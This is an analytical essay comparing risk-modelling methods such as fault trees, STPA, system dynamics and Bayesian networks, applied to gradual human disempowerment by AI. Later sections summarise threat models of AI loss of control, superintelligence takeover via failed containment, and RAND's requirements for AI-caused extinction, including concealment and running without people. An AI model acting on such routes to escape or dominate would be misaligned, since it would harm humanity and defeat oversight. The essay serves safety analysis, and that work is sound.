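An invented example shows how much depends on feedback. Let L be the share of influence that people have lost, where 0 means none and 1 means all of it. There are two domains, the economy and the state, and for simplicity L is always the same in both. Each year, people lose another 0.01 in each domain. They also lose b times whatever they have already lost in the other domain, and win back c times whatever they have lost in this one. Because the two domains move together, a single equation covers both:

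L next year = (1 + b − c) × L + 0.01

| | b | c | Year 10 | Year 19 | Year 30 | Year 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 0 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Reinforcing feedback only | 0.1 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.51 | 1 | 1 |
| Reinforcing and corrective feedback | 0.1 | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.18 |

Without feedback, people have lost half their influence after 50 years. With reinforcing feedback, they have lost half after 19 years and all of it after 26. When a corrective response is added, the loss levels off at 20%, where people win back as much influence each year as they lose.

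Suppose the top event is "People have lost at least half their influence over both the economy and the state within 50 years". The tree has an AND gate with one input for the economy and one for the state. The tree is the same in all three cases, although the top event happens in only two of them. An analyst could give the inputs different probabilities in each case, but would need the equation to find those probabilities.

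A Markov model could reproduce all three futures. If it recorded L in steps of 0.01, each domain would have 101 levels, and the two domains together would have 10,201 states. The equation reproduces the same futures with three numbers, and this compactness is the appeal of system dynamics, a method based on equations of this kind.

### Would people push back?

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Petr Jedlička objects that gradual scenarios leave out corrective feedback, in effect setting c to zero. Ordinary fault trees have the same bias because they cannot show a loss that triggers its own correction.

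Jedlička, a researcher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, describes several social mechanisms that could redirect or reverse the decline. One is how people interpret events, since even a mistaken interpretation can have real effects. Customers who wrongly believe that a bank is about to fail can make it fail by withdrawing their money. Similarly, the public can become angry at AI over layoffs that were caused by bad management.

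Anger can then become organised. English textile workers destroyed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and rioters attacked threshing machines in the early 1830s. More recently, unions in the creative industries have gone on strike for rules on AI use. Jedlička expects stronger resistance this time because many workers at risk are skilled professionals, who may be better able to organise. But people whose income depends on AI would organise too, and Jedlička imagines a conflict between "AI-loyalists" and "anti-AI radicals".

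The European Union regulates AI more strictly than the United States, and the Chinese government keeps tighter control over how companies deploy it. Jedlička therefore doubts Kulveit and colleagues' suggestion that disempowerment would be "global and permanent", and expects regions to take different paths.

Other mechanisms are psychological. Under reactance theory, people who feel that someone is taking away a freedom try to get it back. People can also become attached to machines. In one experiment that Jedlička cites, children bonded within days with robots that could not speak, and turned to them for comfort when separated from their mothers.

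All this could happen before AI can replace most people. Jedlička uses the term "social singularity" for the point at which the expectation of very advanced AI provokes a response strong enough to change how AI develops. A forecast of disempowerment could then help prevent it.

The critique gives good reasons not to assume that c is zero, but it does not show that c is larger than b, which is what matters in the example. If c were 0.05, people would still lose half their influence, after 26 years instead of 19. The machine-breakers may be an example of this, since Jedlička accepts that their direct impact was often short-lived. Some of the mechanisms would even speed up the decline. Loyalists and attachment to AI would weaken resistance. Lock-in, which Jedlička illustrates with the laws and wars that fixed the width of railway tracks, makes early mistakes hard to undo.

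Jedlička acknowledges much of this. A failed uprising could strengthen those in power, and events could follow the gradual scenario for a long time before unrest broke out. Societies have often corrected course, but Jedlička warns that this doesn't guarantee they will do so when machines are more intelligent than people.

### Why resistance might fade

Kulveit and colleagues say that corrective feedback exists today and will break down as AI replaces people, so they do not really set c to zero. For example, societies eventually learned to cope with spam and online radicalisation by developing what Kulveit and colleagues call cultural "antibodies". These take time to develop, and AI could produce new forms of manipulation faster than people learn to recognise them.

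They also answer Jedlička's point about regional differences. A country that limits AI to protect its people gives up some economic growth. If others do not follow, the most powerful economies could end up being those whose people have the least influence. Stronger limits also give companies more reason to evade them.

Other writers had suggested further reasons before Jedlička's critique appeared. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* argues that institutions will come to see human deliberation as a slow and expensive step and remove it, leaving people no way to challenge the result. Sahoo considers boycotts, public consultations and elections a poor defence against cultural loss because the loss is hidden, and these measures work only if people know they have something to object to.

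*Agentic AI* (2026) examines how people lost the ability to challenge earlier technologies. Between 2006 and 2011, any browser extension could intercept and cancel a web request, and volunteer communities maintained the lists of what to block. By 2024, Google's new rules for Chrome extensions had capped the lists, and only other browsers still allowed full blocking. A technical specification now settled a question that users could once contest. The study also found cases of the reverse, and it stresses that results for individuals and the power of organised groups can change independently. People might be satisfied with what AI does for them while losing the means to resist it together.

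*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) provides some direct evidence of reactance to AI companies' decisions. It studied the #Keep4o campaign, in which users protested against OpenAI's withdrawal of its GPT-4o model, and found that a perceived loss of choice turned users' complaints into claims about rights and consent. This only partly supports Jedlička, because the protesters wanted to keep an AI system and so were motivated by attachment as well as reactance. The paper also cites earlier experiments in which people resisted open coercion more strongly than the same restriction when it arose passively. Gradual disempowerment would mostly arise passively, so although mass layoffs might provoke a strong reaction, a slow change in who writes the news might provoke none.

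The equation can represent fading resistance if c shrinks as people lose influence. If c is 0.15 × (1 − L), people who have lost half their influence resist half as strongly. The loss then no longer levels off, but reaches one half in year 60 and becomes total in year 71. The early difference is small, however. In year 10 the loss is 0.083, compared with 0.080 when resistance stays at full strength, and in year 20 it is 0.146, compared with 0.128. Even two decades of careful measurement might therefore not show whether a society will stabilise.

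A stronger response can succeed even if it weakens as people lose influence, but only if it begins in time. Suppose c is 0.25 × (1 − L). If people respond this way from the start, the loss levels off at about 0.08. If they do nothing at first, reinforcing feedback raises L to 0.51 in year 19 and 0.57 in year 20, passing the tipping point of about 0.52. If they start responding in year 19, they slowly regain most of their influence, but if they start the same response in year 20, they eventually lose all of it.

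## Do methods built for drifting systems do better?

Shipping firms, chemical plants and space programmes have also drifted towards disaster over several years while their staff did their normal jobs. Some researchers who studied them concluded that dividing an accident into separate events hides this kind of decline, and they developed other ways to analyse it.

### Drift under cost pressure

Rasmussen's *Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997) describes everyday work as movement inside a space with three boundaries. Beyond the first, the company goes out of business; beyond the second, the staff have more work than they will accept; and beyond the third, accidents can happen. Managers push for lower costs and workers look for easier ways to do things, and both pressures move the work towards the third boundary.

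Backup safeguards hide this movement. Suppose three departments inspect a ship, and each independently misses one dangerous fault in ten. Together they miss only one in a thousand. If two departments drop their inspections to save time, a fault becomes a hundred times more likely to get through. But nothing visible happens, and the third department doesn't know that it is now the only one inspecting the ship.

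Rasmussen's main example is the car ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, which capsized off the Belgian port of Zeebrugge in 1987. Added equipment, overloaded trucks and excess passengers had made the ship less stable. Operations managers had moved it to a different port and put the crew under time pressure. Each department was trying to keep its own costs down, and none had a view of the whole system. By then, one person's act could set off the disaster. Rasmussen argues that preventing such an act usually postpones the accident, because some other normal variation in behaviour will set it off later.

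This closely resembles how firms drop human review in Kulveit and colleagues' argument. But people notice when a system crosses Rasmussen's third boundary because there is an accident, while a society could get no such signal when it passes the point after which people can't regain their influence.

Rasmussen relies on court reports about Zeebrugge, Chernobyl and the chemical disasters at Bhopal and Flixborough. The reports leave out organisations that faced the same pressure and stayed safe, so they can't show how common the drift is. *Modeling Rasmussen's Dynamic Modeling Problem* describes a simulation that reproduces the drift, which shows that Rasmussen's account is coherent but not how often it is true.

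Rasmussen drew the ferry disaster as a causal tree and accepts that the combinations of decisions behind an accident are easy to identify afterwards. They are much harder to see beforehand, when the decisions are spread across several departments. An analyst could add cost pressure to a fault tree as a common cause, but only as something present or absent, so the tree would not show the pressure wearing down one safeguard after another.

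Extra safety margins tend to disappear as people adapt to them, and safety campaigns work only while they last. Rasmussen therefore recommends making the boundary of safe operation visible and letting people practise near it. A drill that tests whether people can still run the power grid without AI would do both for one part of human influence.

### Accidents in which nothing breaks

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, holds that accidents happen because control is missing, mistaken or too late, often without any part breaking. In her model, STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), a controller acts on a process, receives feedback on the result and adjusts, as a thermostat does. The controller can also be a manager, a regulator or a court.

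Leveson and Thomas (2018), in *STPA Handbook*, give several examples, including two in which a device did exactly what its designers had specified. The sensors on the legs of the Mars Polar Lander produced a false signal when the legs unfolded. This was expected behaviour, but the software requirements did not mention it. The software treated the signal as a landing and shut down the engines 40 metres above the surface. In Washington State, a rental company fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled any car that moved with its engine off. When the cars travelled by ferry, the devices disabled them, and tow trucks had to pull them ashore.

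According to Leveson and Thomas, analysts can study the parts of a system separately only if the parts are independent, behave the same alone as they do together, and have no feedback between them. The analysts must also be able to examine the interactions in pairs. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, the economy and the state depend on each other and have feedback between them.

A defender of fault trees can reply that a basic event need not be a broken part. "The software registers a landing when the legs unfold" could be a basic event, and none of the six basic events in the tree for gradual disempowerment is a breakdown. Leveson's criticism is more convincing as a point about analysts, who may overlook events in which no part fails because they are looking for failures.

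Leveson and Thomas report that STPA, the method based on STAMP, found all the causal scenarios that fault trees and other older methods did, found many more, and cost less. But both have developed and promoted the method, so independent comparisons would be better evidence.

### STPA applied to political influence

The sketch below applies the four steps of STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis) to political influence in an invented country where an AI system decides who receives welfare benefits.

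The first step is to define losses and hazards. A loss is any outcome that the people concerned find unacceptable. A hazard is a state of the system that leads to a loss in the worst conditions. Leveson and Thomas separate the two because designers can stop a nuclear plant releasing radioactive material but cannot control the wind that carries it to a city. Here, the loss is "people permanently lose their influence over the state", and the hazard is "the state runs a programme that voters cannot stop or change". The analyst reverses the hazard to get a safety constraint: voters must be able to stop or change any programme the state runs.

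In the second step, the analyst draws the control structure, which shows who controls whom and how each controller learns the result.

| Controller | What it controls | Means of control | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voters | Parliament | Elections, protests | News, personal experience |
| Parliament | Ministry | Laws, budgets, inquiries | Ministers' reports, audits |
| Ministry | AI system | Instructions, updates, shutdown | Samples of decisions, appeals |

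The third step is to ask how each control action could be unsafe. There are four possibilities, shown here for parliament's power to suspend the AI system:

- **Missing when needed:** parliament leaves the system running while it wrongly rejects thousands of claims.
- **Harmful when given:** parliament suspends the system when no officials can replace it, and payments stop.
- **Badly timed:** parliament acts only after the ministry has dismissed its experienced staff.
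- **Wrong duration:** parliament lifts the suspension before anyone has fixed the fault.

In the fourth step, the analyst looks for scenarios that explain these actions. In one scenario, the ministry checks the samples with a second AI system that makes the same mistakes as the first, and people whose claims were wrongly rejected don't know that they can appeal. Parliament sees a low error rate and leaves the system running. In another, parliament orders a suspension, but the ministry can't function without the system and finds a legal exemption.

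Event P1 in the fault tree is that votes, lawsuits and protests no longer change what the state does. The control structure in this sketch adds where the connection between a vote and its effect could be lost, including in the feedback voters use to judge whether there is anything to object to.

STPA has no obvious place, however, for the implicit influence people have because the state needs taxes and soldiers. Nobody issues that need as an instruction. Leveson and Thomas count self-interest and culture as forms of control, so an analyst could add the need to the diagram, but there would still be no controller whose mistakes the analyst could examine. STPA is therefore better suited to votes and lawsuits than to the state's dependence on people, which Kulveit and colleagues think may matter more.

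Public institutions have lost control in roughly this way. Dulac, Owens and colleagues (2007), in *Demonstration of a New Dynamic Approach to Risk Analysis*, describe the contamination of the water supply in Walkerton, Canada. Two government ministries each thought the other had followed up earlier reports of poor water quality. A series of decisions that each seemed safe had weakened the controls until any small error could cause a major accident. Leveson and Cutcher-Gershenfeld, in *What System Safety Engineering Can Learn from the Columbia Accident*, argue that the safety programme NASA set up after the Apollo fire kept its name but lost most of its important functions, which disappeared or went to contractors.

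### NASA's safety authority

After the loss of the space shuttle Columbia in 2003, NASA created an Independent Technical Authority to make safety decisions without pressure from budgets and launch schedules. In *Using System Dynamics for Safety and Risk Management in Complex Engineering Systems*, Dulac, Leveson and colleagues (2005) examined how the authority might fail. They combined control analysis with system dynamics, which Jay Forrester created at MIT in the 1950s. A system-dynamics model consists of stocks, such as the number of experienced engineers, and flows that change them, such as hiring and retirement. Reinforcing and balancing feedback loops connect the stocks and flows, often with delays.

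Dulac and colleagues first built a simple model of the decline in safety before the Columbia accident. Successful launches raised expectations, which increased the pressure to launch more. Fixing problems made people complacent, and complacency and budget cuts reduced the effort put into safety. Accidents usually came years later, so the cuts seemed harmless and encouraged further cuts. In the simulation, risk rose and fell in cycles. Dulac and colleagues concluded that managers should examine safety most carefully when a programme looks most successful.

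For the new authority, the researchers first drew the control structure and considered four kinds of failure. The authority could approve unsafe decisions, block safe ones, decide too slowly, or make good decisions that had no effect. The researchers applied these to each part of NASA and listed about 250 risks. They then used a larger model, built from nine smaller ones, to help decide which risks to monitor. About three quarters of the risks corresponded to variables in the model.

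They ran this model 200 times, varying the authority's starting conditions by up to 30% in either direction. In more than 75% of the runs, the authority kept risk low for a long time, although complacency gradually weakened it. In the other runs, the authority's influence rose quickly and then collapsed. Accidents followed, and NASA put more resources into safety, but by then the authority had lost too much credibility to make much difference. Overwhelmed staff issued large numbers of waivers that let flights continue without meeting the usual requirements.

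The second outcome is an example of correction that arrives too late. A fault tree for "a serious accident happens" could include a discredited safety authority as a basic event, but it would not explain how the authority became discredited. The 75% depends on the model's structure and on the range of conditions the researchers chose, so it is not a forecast. They based the model on accident reports, books, interviews and Leveson's own experience of NASA.

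The study also separated early signs of trouble from late ones. Waivers piled up only once risk was rising fast. The number of incidents under investigation gave an earlier warning, and the authority's ability to keep recruiting the best engineers looked especially promising as an early sign. A political equivalent might be whether capable people still want to become judges, legislators or reporters. Dulac and colleagues say their indicators still need testing on the real organisation.

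A model of this kind can also produce results that contradict what managers expect. In their 2007 report, Dulac and colleagues simulated the development of new NASA spacecraft, with help from 44 NASA employees. In the simulation, enforcing the schedule very strictly changed the completion time by less than 2% but greatly reduced safety.

### From space shuttles to AI

Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, adapt Leveson's approach to AI. They study the simplest arrangement, in which people oversee a system that contains AI, and list ways the overseers could lose control of it. The AI might act faster than the overseers can respond. They might know they should shut it down but refuse because their business or a vital service depends on it. They might also relax the safety rules because there have been no accidents,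 when they have only been lucky.

The study's worked example is a hypothetical intelligence agency that uses an AI agent to monitor chat groups for bomb plots. The loss is a bomb exploding in a crowded area, and the hazard is a threat that nobody identifies. Human overseers check samples of flagged and unflagged conversations, and compare the agent's results with threats they learn about elsewhere. They can update the agent or change which terms it looks for. In one scenario, they depend on the agent so heavily that they keep using its results despite repeated errors. In another, adding a keyword changes the agent's behaviour in unexpected ways.

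Barrett and colleagues found their framework easy to apply, and many entries in their general list were relevant to the example. That shows the list is usable, but because the example was invented, it can't show whether the list would catch dangers that overseers would otherwise miss. They don't claim that the framework is the best one or that it finds every danger.

They mention gradual disempowerment as one reason for their work, but their detailed analysis leaves out most of what it involves. It excludes regulators and other higher levels of control, interactions between separate AI systems, and human controllers who use AI to help them decide. The last exclusion covers AI advice to voters and officials, which is one of the main ways that people might lose control of the state. They also say they have not fully dealt with systems that have no single controller, which would include an economy.

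Methods built for drifting systems do address slow decline in a single system. Weaknesses can build up for years until some event exposes several at once, so these methods include regular audits and checks whenever the system changes. In a ministry, such a check would mean asking what control people lose each time AI replaces an official, even if the service improves.

### Degrees of dependence

A Bayesian network is a diagram whose arrows run from causes to effects, with a table that gives the probability of each effect for every combination of its causes. An AND gate is a special case in which every probability is 0 or 1. The next table compares an AND gate with a Bayesian network for the economic channel, using invented figures for the network.

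| Strikes and purchases no longer change what firms do (E1) | Firms no longer need people (E2) | Chance of losing the channel: AND gate | Chance of losing the channel: Bayesian network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 1 | 0.95 |
| No | Yes | 0 | 0.40 |
| Yes | No | 0 | 0.15 |
| No | No | 0 | 0.02 |

An analyst can use the network to represent the view that people would probably keep some influence over firms that no longer needed them, whereas the AND gate allows only a yes or no answer.

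Bayesian networks also make it easy to use new evidence. The earlier calculation with a common factor was already a small network. The factor, that AI would do nearly all work more cheaply than people, had a 0.25 chance of holding, and people had a 0.3 chance of losing each channel. Suppose we learn that people have lost the economic channel. The chance that the factor holds rises to 0.25 × 0.9 / 0.3 = 0.75. The chance of losing the political channel then rises from 0.3 to 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7. If we learned instead that people had kept the economic channel, the chance of losing the political channel would fall to about 0.13.

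*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes the same advantages, but also serious limits. Like a fault tree, a standard Bayesian network can't contain loops. An analyst can get around this by copying each event for each time period, but then has many more probabilities to estimate. The table of probabilities for an effect also doubles in size with each yes-or-no cause, so an effect with ten causes needs 1,024 entries, and for human influence nearly all of them would be guesses.

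### No agreement on the right model

Jackson and colleagues drew on a workshop with 22 experts in AI safety, cybersecurity, risk modelling and governance. Their paper covers catastrophic misuse of AI and parts of the loss-of-control problem. It does not cover job losses, though they think some of the same questions about method may arise there.

There appears to be no consensus on whether fault trees, event trees, Bayesian networks or other structures suit particular AI risks. Most current models describe a single moment, although attackers and defenders keep adapting to each other. Modellers can build in these changes, which requires more estimates, or update a static model often, which requires staff and money that the field lacks. Most models also treat their inputs as independent, partly because estimating the connections between them is so laborious. Five inputs form 10 pairs to estimate,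 and ten inputs form 45.

Many participants favoured using several models, because different questions require different ones. A regulator deciding whether a risk has crossed a threshold needs a model that is clear about the threshold, while someone choosing between safeguards needs one that represents how each safeguard works. Even when models give different estimates of the size of a risk, the same safeguard may reduce it most in all of them.

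Agreement among models is weaker evidence for a policy if the models share an assumption. Three models of gradual disempowerment could all support the same policy because their builders assumed that voters would resist. Weather forecasters can give more weight to models that have predicted well, but nobody can do this for a permanent loss of human influence, because there are no past cases to check the models against.

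Defenders of probabilistic risk assessment, the tradition that includes fault trees, argue for adapting it to AI. Critics say it works only when analysts can list the possible failures in advance. In response, *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) proposes a more systematic search. As Jackson and colleagues describe it, assessors examine an AI system's capabilities, knowledge and access, and the areas of society it could affect. They trace possible harms both forwards from the system and backwards from the damage. They then place each risk in a broad band and record their assumptions, so that they don't have to give precise probabilities without failure records.

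*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) compares methods including fault trees, STPA and Bayesian networks. According to Jackson and colleagues, the paper proposes firm guarantees against outcomes society can never accept and probabilities for other risks. It describes the lack of connection between capability tests, safety arguments and partial risk studies as the main obstacle to progress.

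The systematic search is a reasonable answer to the complaint that analysts look only for familiar failures. It answers Rasmussen less well, because assessors would have to repeat it as the system drifted. Jackson and colleagues call Wisakanto and colleagues' approach robust and defensible, but Wisakanto co-wrote the workshop paper. The proposal for guarantees is hard to apply to gradual disempowerment. A permanent loss of human influence is an obvious candidate for an outcome society can never accept, but nobody knows how to guarantee that a society will avoid it.

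### What happens to necessary conditions

A fault tree's cut sets show whether an event is necessary. STPA has no equivalent test. It lists scenarios, such as NASA's 250 risks, without showing which combinations would be enough to cause the loss or which single change would block them all. The safety constraint specifies what would prevent the hazard, but only because it is the hazard restated as something that must not happen.

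A Bayesian network shows how much an event changes the probability of the top event. In the earlier example, the common factor greatly raises that probability but is neither necessary nor sufficient. The network would show that an event was strictly necessary only if the analyst had entered zeros in the right places in the probability tables.

With a system-dynamics model, an analyst can switch off one cause and run the simulation again. Six causes that are either on or off have 64 combinations, so the analyst could run them all and work out the cut sets, but twenty causes have more than a million. The results would also hold only for the chosen rates and starting dates. In the earlier example of a delayed response, a one-year difference in timing changed the outcome, so "people respond" is too vague to be a basic event.

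Losing the cut sets would be a serious drawback for a reactor, whose engineers know most of the routes to failure. It would matter less for a society, where any claim that an event is necessary for failure covers only the routes someone has identified. But a fault tree's strictness makes its claims easier to refute, as the case of the 200 rulers with automated police showed. In a Bayesian network, an analyst could have accommodated the same case by raising one probability from 0.02 to 0.05.

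## What happened when such trees were drawn for social outcomes?

Analysts have drawn fault trees for failing schools, accidental nuclear war and a catastrophe caused by AI. RAND has worked backwards from human extinction in much the same way, and social scientists use a closely related method to explain revolutions and welfare states. Their results are a better guide to how well the method works on societies than any comparison with valves and missiles.

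### Schools and training

Belle Ruth Witkin and Kent Stephens brought fault trees into education planning in the late 1960s, a few years after Bell Laboratories devised them. The Alameda County School Department in California assessed the method in *A Research Tool for Educational Planning*, a report written under the federal Elementary and Secondary Education Act. Stephens (1974), in *A Fault Tree Approach to Analysis of Behavioral Systems*, presented the method as a way to raise any system's chance of success by finding its most likely failures. Analysts later applied it to government-funded human services and to staff training. *An Operations Research Tool for Identifying and Reducing Undesired Events in Training*, a conference paper, covers its use in training.

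The top event in Stephens's version is a precise statement of a failure that matters to a particular decision. As an invented example, suppose a college's top event is "half of this year's welding graduates have no welding job a year later". Suppose also that there are three problems: employers are hiring too few people, the course teaches outdated skills, and students don't know how to apply. If each problem keeps a different fifth of the graduates out of work, 60% have no job, and solving any one problem lowers the figure to 40%. The top event therefore requires all three problems, so they are joined by an AND gate. But if outdated skills alone kept half the graduates out of work, that problem would be a cut set by itself.

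An engineer can tell from a wiring diagram which gate to use. But in the college, the gate depends on how large each problem is, and the same would be true of a society's loss of influence.

This early work shows that people who ran schools and training could use the format. To find out whether it helped them, someone would have to compare similar schools with and without fault trees, or at least check whether the failures ranked as most likely in a tree were the ones that later happened.

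### Nuclear war by mistake

Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013), in *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*, chose a much more specific top event, in which the United States or Russia launches nuclear missiles because it wrongly believes the other has attacked. The tree separates launches in calm periods from launches during a crisis. In its main branches, a launch happens only if there is a serious false alarm, officers report it to the country's leader as a probable attack, and the leader decides to launch.

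Political relations affect the tree through its crisis branch. According to an account that Barrett and colleagues quote, US commanders gave equal weight to satellites, radar and strategic intelligence, and any two of the three were enough for a high-confidence warning. In a crisis, intelligence already suggests an attack, so one faulty sensor is enough to produce that warning. Bad relations between two governments can therefore remove a safeguard that engineers built into the hardware.

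Barrett and colleagues had records for some of the inputs. Between 1977 and 1983, US sensors produced 43 to 255 first-level alerts a year, and either none or two a year reached the second level. For crises, the researchers assumed a most likely rate of one in 50 years, counting only the Cuban Missile Crisis, and a maximum of about three in 50 years. They then ran 10,000 simulations.

The average estimate was a 2% chance of such a war each year, and the median was 0.9%. The 90% interval ran from 0.02% to 7%, a 350-fold range. About half the average risk came from calm periods, but this depended on assuming that leaders might believe a warning at such times.

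The tree was more useful for comparing causes and remedies. Ordinary false alarms produced far more serious warnings than terrorist attacks did, so the large uncertainty about nuclear terrorism hardly affected the total. If both countries kept their missile submarines far from each other's coasts, leaders would have longer to recognise a false alarm, and the median risk would fall from 0.9% to 0.3%, or to 0.5% if only one country did so. Barrett and colleagues advise readers to give such trends more weight than the totals.

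The hardest input to estimate was the probability that a leader would launch in response to a false alarm, because no leader has ever done so. Barrett and colleagues started by treating every probability from 0 to 1 as equally likely, then updated on the occasions when a leader considered launching and did not. After n such occasions, this rule gives an average probability of 1/(n + 2). They knew of one occasion when a leader had explicitly considered retaliating, after Russia's warning system picked up a Norwegian research rocket in 1995. That gives an average of 1/3, which depends more on the rule than on the evidence because there is so little history. Ten occasions would give 1/12.

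Barrett and colleagues also checked their estimate against the 37 years from 1975 to 2012, in which no such war occurred. That record would count against a best estimate above 8% a year, and theirs was well below that. But the check is weak, because even a 2% annual risk would leave a 47% chance of 37 years without a war, and a 0.1% risk would leave a 96% chance. The cryptographer Martin Hellman had estimated a risk of about 1% a year for nuclear war from all causes. This is close to their median, but it isn't independent support, because they took their crisis rate from him.

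Other researchers continued this work. *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War* (Baum, de Neufville and Barrett, 2018) addressed nuclear war in general. In *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, Hellman argues that the engineers' approach could reveal routes to nuclear war that people would otherwise miss, but that it needs much more research before it can be as useful for deterrence as it is for reactors. There is less sign that governments adopted the approach. A later RAND report, which also used simple fault trees, observed that the United States did not appear to consistently use any method for assessing the risk of inadvertent nuclear war.

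### A catastrophe from superintelligence

Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, applied the method to an event with no records. In their scenario, people build an AI system that improves itself until it far exceeds human intelligence. The system gains enough power to dominate the world and uses that power to cause a global catastrophe. The tree has two main branches with three conditions each, and all six must hold for the catastrophe to occur.

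| The AI gains a decisive advantage | The AI uses it to cause a catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Self-improvement can produce a superintelligence | Human attempts to make its goals safe fail |
| People build a system capable of it | The AI does not make its own goals safe |
| Containment fails | Nothing deters the AI |

Barrett and Baum attached each possible intervention to the events it might affect, but gave no probabilities. The interventions included review boards that could stop risky research projects and AI systems that could prevent other AI systems from taking over.

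Barrett and Baum could not determine whether two gates in their fault tree should be AND or OR. Developers might make an AI system's goals safe before it starts improving itself, or correct them while it improves, and nobody knew whether one of these would be enough or both were necessary. The same uncertainty applied to four kinds of safety measure that developers might build in beforehand. Barrett and Baum labelled both gates "AND/OR?" and suggested giving each possible combination a probability.

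An example with invented numbers shows how much was left open. Suppose the four built-in measures and correction during self-improvement each have a 50% chance of failing, and all five failures are independent. The table gives the chance that the AI's goals end up unsafe.

| | Any one built-in measure is enough | All four built-in measures are necessary |
|---|---|---|
| Either stage is enough | 3% | 47% |
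| Both stages are necessary | 53% | 97% |

Drawing the tree did not narrow this range, but it identified a question for researchers to work on. Barrett and Baum call the combination of measures needed for safe goals a key uncertainty.

An explicit gate also makes mistakes easier to find. Barrett and Baum write that containment fails if limits on self-improvement fail "or" if containment of the resulting superintelligence fails. Their next sentence says that both must fail. The second version must be right, since an AI system that never became superintelligent would not need further containment. If each failure had an independent 50% chance, using "or" instead of "and" would triple the risk from 25% to 75%.

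The top event is a major global catastrophe, and Barrett and Baum deliberately leave open what counts as one. They do assume, for the purposes of the paper, that humanity's loss of control over its own destiny is not a catastrophe in itself, though they acknowledge that others may dispute this. Under that assumption, people could permanently lose all their influence without the top event occurring.

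They called the tree version 1.0 and expected to revise it as the field developed. The 2026 bow-tie study did supply probabilities for a related event, the loss of human control.

### RAND and human extinction

RAND's *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025) is about an event with a clear boundary, because humans are not extinct if even one group survives that can revive the species. Michael Vermeer, who proposed the study, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. The team set out to disprove its own hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat.

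The RAND team considered nuclear war, engineered diseases and deliberate heating of the planet. Even if an AI system launched all of the world's roughly 12,000 warheads, some people would probably survive. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000, and a few thousand might be enough for the species to recover. The team could not rule out extinction from a combination of diseases, but an AI system would also have to reach communities that had isolated themselves. Very powerful greenhouse gases were the clearest threat, since a few hundred megatons could make the whole Earth uninhabitable. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes the report as calling the greenhouse gas scenario "a potential falsification of our hypothesis", though the report acknowledged that it was unclear how AI would be instrumental.

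Working backwards from these routes, the team identified four things an AI system would need:

- the goal of causing extinction;
- control over the physical systems that create the threat;
- the ability to persuade people to help and to hide what it was doing;
- the ability to keep running without people.

Vermeer says that an attempt would fail without all four, so a fault tree would join them with an AND gate.

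*Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* (Existential Risk Observatory, 2025) objects that RAND gave no reason why an advanced AI system would use only these three routes. It also argues that conquerors seldom need to kill everyone. The bombing of Rotterdam in 1940 killed about 1,150 people, and the Netherlands, a country of nine million, surrendered. An AI system that had gained control in this way could cause extinction later, by any means and over any length of time. A commenter replied that this moves the goalposts, because RAND had deliberately chosen to study methods of extinction.

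Both points are fair. RAND answered the question it asked, but its four requirements are necessary only for the routes it examined. Kulveit and colleagues describe another route, in which people can no longer compete with machines for land, energy and food. That process doesn't require an AI system with the goal of killing anyone. RAND's last requirement does apply to it, since machines would have to keep running without human workers before they could outlast people.

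The three routes can also combine. The report notes that a disease might not have to kill more than 99% of people if nuclear weapons then struck the surviving population centres. An analyst who assessed each route separately would miss that cut set.

Vermeer recommends reducing nuclear arsenals, restricting the most powerful greenhouse gases, improving surveillance for pandemics and investing in AI safety research, and opposes shutting down AI development. The first three measures would make known routes harder regardless of what an AI system could do, but they offer much less protection against routes nobody has listed.

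### Learning from past cases

A fault-tree analyst starts from how a system works. Qualitative comparative analysis, which the sociologist Charles Ragin developed, finds similar combinations by comparing past cases. A researcher records whether each condition on a list is true or false in each case, then looks for conditions that made no difference. Suppose every country with A, B and C had a revolution, and so did every country with A and B but without C. The researcher can drop C, because A and B are enough. Repeating this step leaves the smallest sufficient combinations, whose members are typically INUS conditions in Mackie's sense.

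*Two-Level Theories and Fuzzy Sets* (Goertz and Mahoney, 2004) describes a study by Alexander Hicks and colleagues of how welfare states arose in the 1920s. Hicks and colleagues counted a country as a welfare state if it had at least three of four programmes: old-age pensions, health insurance, compensation for injured workers and unemployment benefits. They found three routes to becoming a welfare state.

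| Route | Conditions present | Conditions absent |
|---|---|---|
| Bismarckian | Mobilised working class, patriarchal state | Catholic government, unitary democracy |
| Liberal-Labour | Mobilised working class, unitary democracy | Catholic government |
| Catholic | Mobilised working class, patriarchal state, Catholic government, unitary democracy | Liberal government |

A mobilised working class appears in every route, so it was necessary among the countries studied. This fits Kulveit and colleagues' view that states serve people partly because they have to. An ordinary fault tree has no equivalent of the right-hand column, because it can't include the absence of a condition as a cause.

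### Skocpol's theory of revolution

The best-known test of such a theory concerns *States and Social Revolutions* (1979), in which the sociologist Theda Skocpol compares France, Russia and China, which had social revolutions, with countries that came close to having one. As Goertz and Mahoney reconstruct the argument, a social revolution happens if and only if the state breaks down and the peasants revolt. Any one of three causes can produce a state breakdown: pressure from foreign powers, a dominant class strong enough to block reform, or a backward rural economy. Either of two causes can produce a peasant revolt: peasants' ability to organise themselves, or the vulnerability of landlords.

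This is an AND gate over two OR gates. It has six minimal cut sets, each pairing one cause of breakdown with one cause of revolt. It also has two minimal path sets, because a government could prevent revolution by removing all three causes of breakdown or both causes of revolt.

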